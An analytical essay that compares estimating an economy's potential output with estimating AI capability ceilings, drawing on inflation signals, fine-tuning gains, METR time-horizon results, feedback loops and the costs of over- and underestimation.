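Economists can check an estimate of potential output against inflation, which GDP figures don't contain. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2021), a trade association for financial firms, did this for the euro area's 2020 output gap, which the IMF put at −5.1 percent. Core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy, was lower than a gap of that size would normally produce. The IIF divided the unexplained shortfall in inflation by the amount each point of slack usually lowers inflation. If a point of slack lowers inflation by 0.2 points, for example, inflation 0.6 points below the prediction implies 3 more points of slack. The IIF's corrected gap was about −8 percent.

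Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using a model with a large set of economic and financial data, they consistently estimate less slack between 2012 and 2024 than official institutions did. They attribute low core inflation to a fall in its long-run trend. If they are right, official estimates of euro-area potential were too high for most of that period, when critics thought they were too low.

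Inflation, the main outside signal in economics, can't always show even whether an estimate of potential output is too high or too low. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) points out that changes in expectations or import costs can move inflation while slack stays the same. *Is Inflation Driven by Aggregate or Sectoral Output Gaps?* (Morley and Zhang, 2025) finds that weighting the output gaps of separate sectors explains inflation better than using one gap for the whole economy. A single AI index may also be too coarse, since a model can be far below its ceiling in one field and close to it in another.

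### What could serve as an outside signal for AI?

Fine-tuning gains are one candidate. Zhang and colleagues found that the possible gain depends heavily on the task. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the upper boundary for post-trained models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but far below it on hard mathematics and instruction following.

Unlike inflation, this signal is in the same units as the score, so nobody has to estimate a conversion rate. But a small gain proves little, and finished products probably gain less than the models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Outsiders also usually need a company's cooperation to fine-tune its best models.

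Another candidate is a real-world feat that goes beyond a model's test results. Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run), or moved a giant game to another platform. These jobs would take one person weeks or months, while the best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. She thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such work because its specifications were extremely precise.

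One such success shows that a feat is possible, but not how often agents achieve it. People publicise the agent that wrote a compiler but seldom the ones that failed. Someone may also have spent weeks preparing the instructions and tests. To measure capability from such feats, an evaluator would need a list of attempts drawn up before anyone knew the results, and a record of how much people helped.

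AI agents look less capable in everyday use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. The 46 percent success rate suggests a 50 percent horizon of about 3 hours, less than a tenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in METR's tests.

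These figures show that a high score on self-contained tasks can come with much lower performance at work. They can't show that the tests overstate the ceiling, since an agent may fail at a company's research because nobody gave it the background a colleague would have, which is itself weak elicitation. Feats and everyday use therefore push the estimate in opposite directions, as the two readings of euro-area inflation did, partly because they involve different kinds of work.

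The amount of work that agents do is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, lines of code changed and experiments. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September its agents were doing three days of work for each day of work by a human researcher. Kahn also reports that people had stepped in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. All these numbers can rise because researchers use the same model more, just as inflation can rise because oil costs more.

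Outsiders also see less of the evidence about AI capability than about potential output. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, but the best signals about AI are inside companies. Anthropic said it made redactions in METR's assessment because the information could help other AI developers.

Some economists suggest a more active test, in which central banks occasionally let the economy run above its estimated potential to see where inflation begins. The equivalent for AI is elicitation, which is usually less risky because pushing too hard wastes some computing instead of causing inflation across a whole country, provided that the agent stays inside the test.

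### One economy and many models

GDP describes one continuing economy. The goods in it change, but US statisticians link each year to the next using prices from both years. A series of best AI scores combines different models from different companies, often on different tests, and each change of model or test can alter how far the scores fall below the capability ceiling.

Suppose the record in the first year belongs to a company that puts little effort into elicitation and scores 8 points below what its model could do. Two years later, the record belongs to a company that tunes its setups carefully and scores only 2 points below what its model could do. The record scores then overstate progress by 6 points, although neither company has improved its methods. METR considered a similar possibility at Anthropic, where low early scores could explain part of the apparent acceleration.

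Changing the test can have the same effect. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, so the old and new series overlap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes most of the change in those horizons to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small part to new testing software. An overlap can remove a jump in level between two tests, but it can't guarantee that both measure the same thing further up the scale. METR (2026) acknowledges that nobody has clearly defined the population its tasks come from, so reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends. For instance, METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months need several people.

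### Can a low estimate make itself true?

In economics, a low estimate of potential output can lead to budget cuts that reduce output, which then lowers the next estimate. *Fiscal Policy, Potential Output and the Shifting Goalposts* (Fatás, 2018) describes how this may have happened in Europe between 2010 and 2014.

The size of the loop depends on three numbers. Let $\kappa$ be the share of a fall in output that economists count as lost potential, $\tau$ the spending cut for each unit of lost potential, and $\mu$ the fall in output for each unit of spending cut. If the loop runs its full course, Fatás's steps combine to give

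$$\text{total fall}=\frac{\text{first fall}}{1-\kappa\tau\mu}$$

In *Europe's fiscal policy doom loop*, Fatás puts $\kappa$ at 0.65 to 0.85 within a year. With illustrative values of 0.75 for $\kappa$, 0.45 for $\tau$ and 1.5 for $\mu$, a 1 percent fall in output becomes a 2 percent fall. If $\mu$ is only 0.5, the fall is 1.2 percent. These figures leave out any natural recovery, so they show how strong the loop could be and don't estimate what happened. *Potential Output Pessimism and Austerity in the European Union* reproduces this pattern in a full model of the economy in which policymakers learn about potential output.

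The loop can also run upwards. Heimberger and Kapeller (2016) argue in *The performativity of potential output* that the European Commission's pre-crisis estimates encouraged private debt and housing bubbles.

A low estimate of an AI model's capability could also be self-perpetuating. If everyone believes a model is poor at chemistry, few people will spend money on eliciting better chemistry performance from it, and its score will stay low. No study has measured how often this happens. In an economy, a low estimate of potential output can come true because workers lose skills and firms cancel factories. A model's ability doesn't shrink when it goes unused, so the next person who tries can still elicit it.

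Unlike a fixed model's capability, the frontier depends on investment. If investors expect little progress, companies may train smaller models, and the actual frontier will be lower. High expectations could likewise attract investment that raises it. This is the closest AI parallel to the European loop, though it works through training budgets rather than elicitation.

### What each kind of error costs

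Overestimating and underestimating potential output both do harm, though policymakers can adjust policy when new data arrive. Fatás thinks badly timed budget policy probably does more damage in a slump, when spending cuts reduce output more.

For dangerous AI capabilities, underestimates are usually worse than overestimates. An overestimate might delay a harmless product by a few months, but if a company publishes a model's weights and someone later elicits a dangerous skill, the company can't take the model back. For someone who wants to hand over a job to a model, though, an overestimate is worse. That person may also need very high reliability, which is hard to measure. METR calculates that estimating a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole January set.

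The best estimate to act on therefore depends on the decision. Suppose each point of underestimation costs $c_u$ and each point of overestimation costs $c_o$. The choice with the lowest expected cost is the percentile

$$\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

of the range of plausible values. If the two costs are equal, that is the median. If underestimates cost nine times as much, it is the 90th percentile. METR used the 97.5th percentile in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which would be the best choice for someone who thought underestimates were 39 times as costly. METR gave no such ratio, but anyone who picks a percentile implies one.

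High percentiles work badly when the data are poor. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the interval was 66. If the danger threshold were 20 hours, a warning based on the upper end would have been triggered mainly because the test had too few long tasks. Better measurement would help more than choosing a different percentile.

### Sources of error and their remedies

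| Source of error | Estimate of potential output | Estimate of AI capability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long slump, or weak elicitation | Too low | Too low | Use unemployment and inflation; try stronger setups and fine-tuning |
| Averaging when shortfalls are one-sided | Too low, if the plucking model is right | Too low | Estimate the upper edge, with an allowance for luck |
| A change in the pace of growth | Too low after a speed-up, too high after a slowdown | The same | Compare forecasts from several periods |
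| A shortfall that grows or shrinks | Trend too shallow or too steep | The same | Retest old models with current methods |
| A boom, or luck, memorised answers and cheating | Too high | Too high | Check inflation; repeat the test on new private questions and read the transcripts |
| The test limit | Does not arise | Usually too low, but time horizons can come out too high | Add harder tasks |
| Decisions based on the estimate | Can make a wrong estimate come true | Can keep scores low, but leaves a fixed model's ceiling unchanged | Rely less on the estimate in budget rules; elicit even where a model seems weak |
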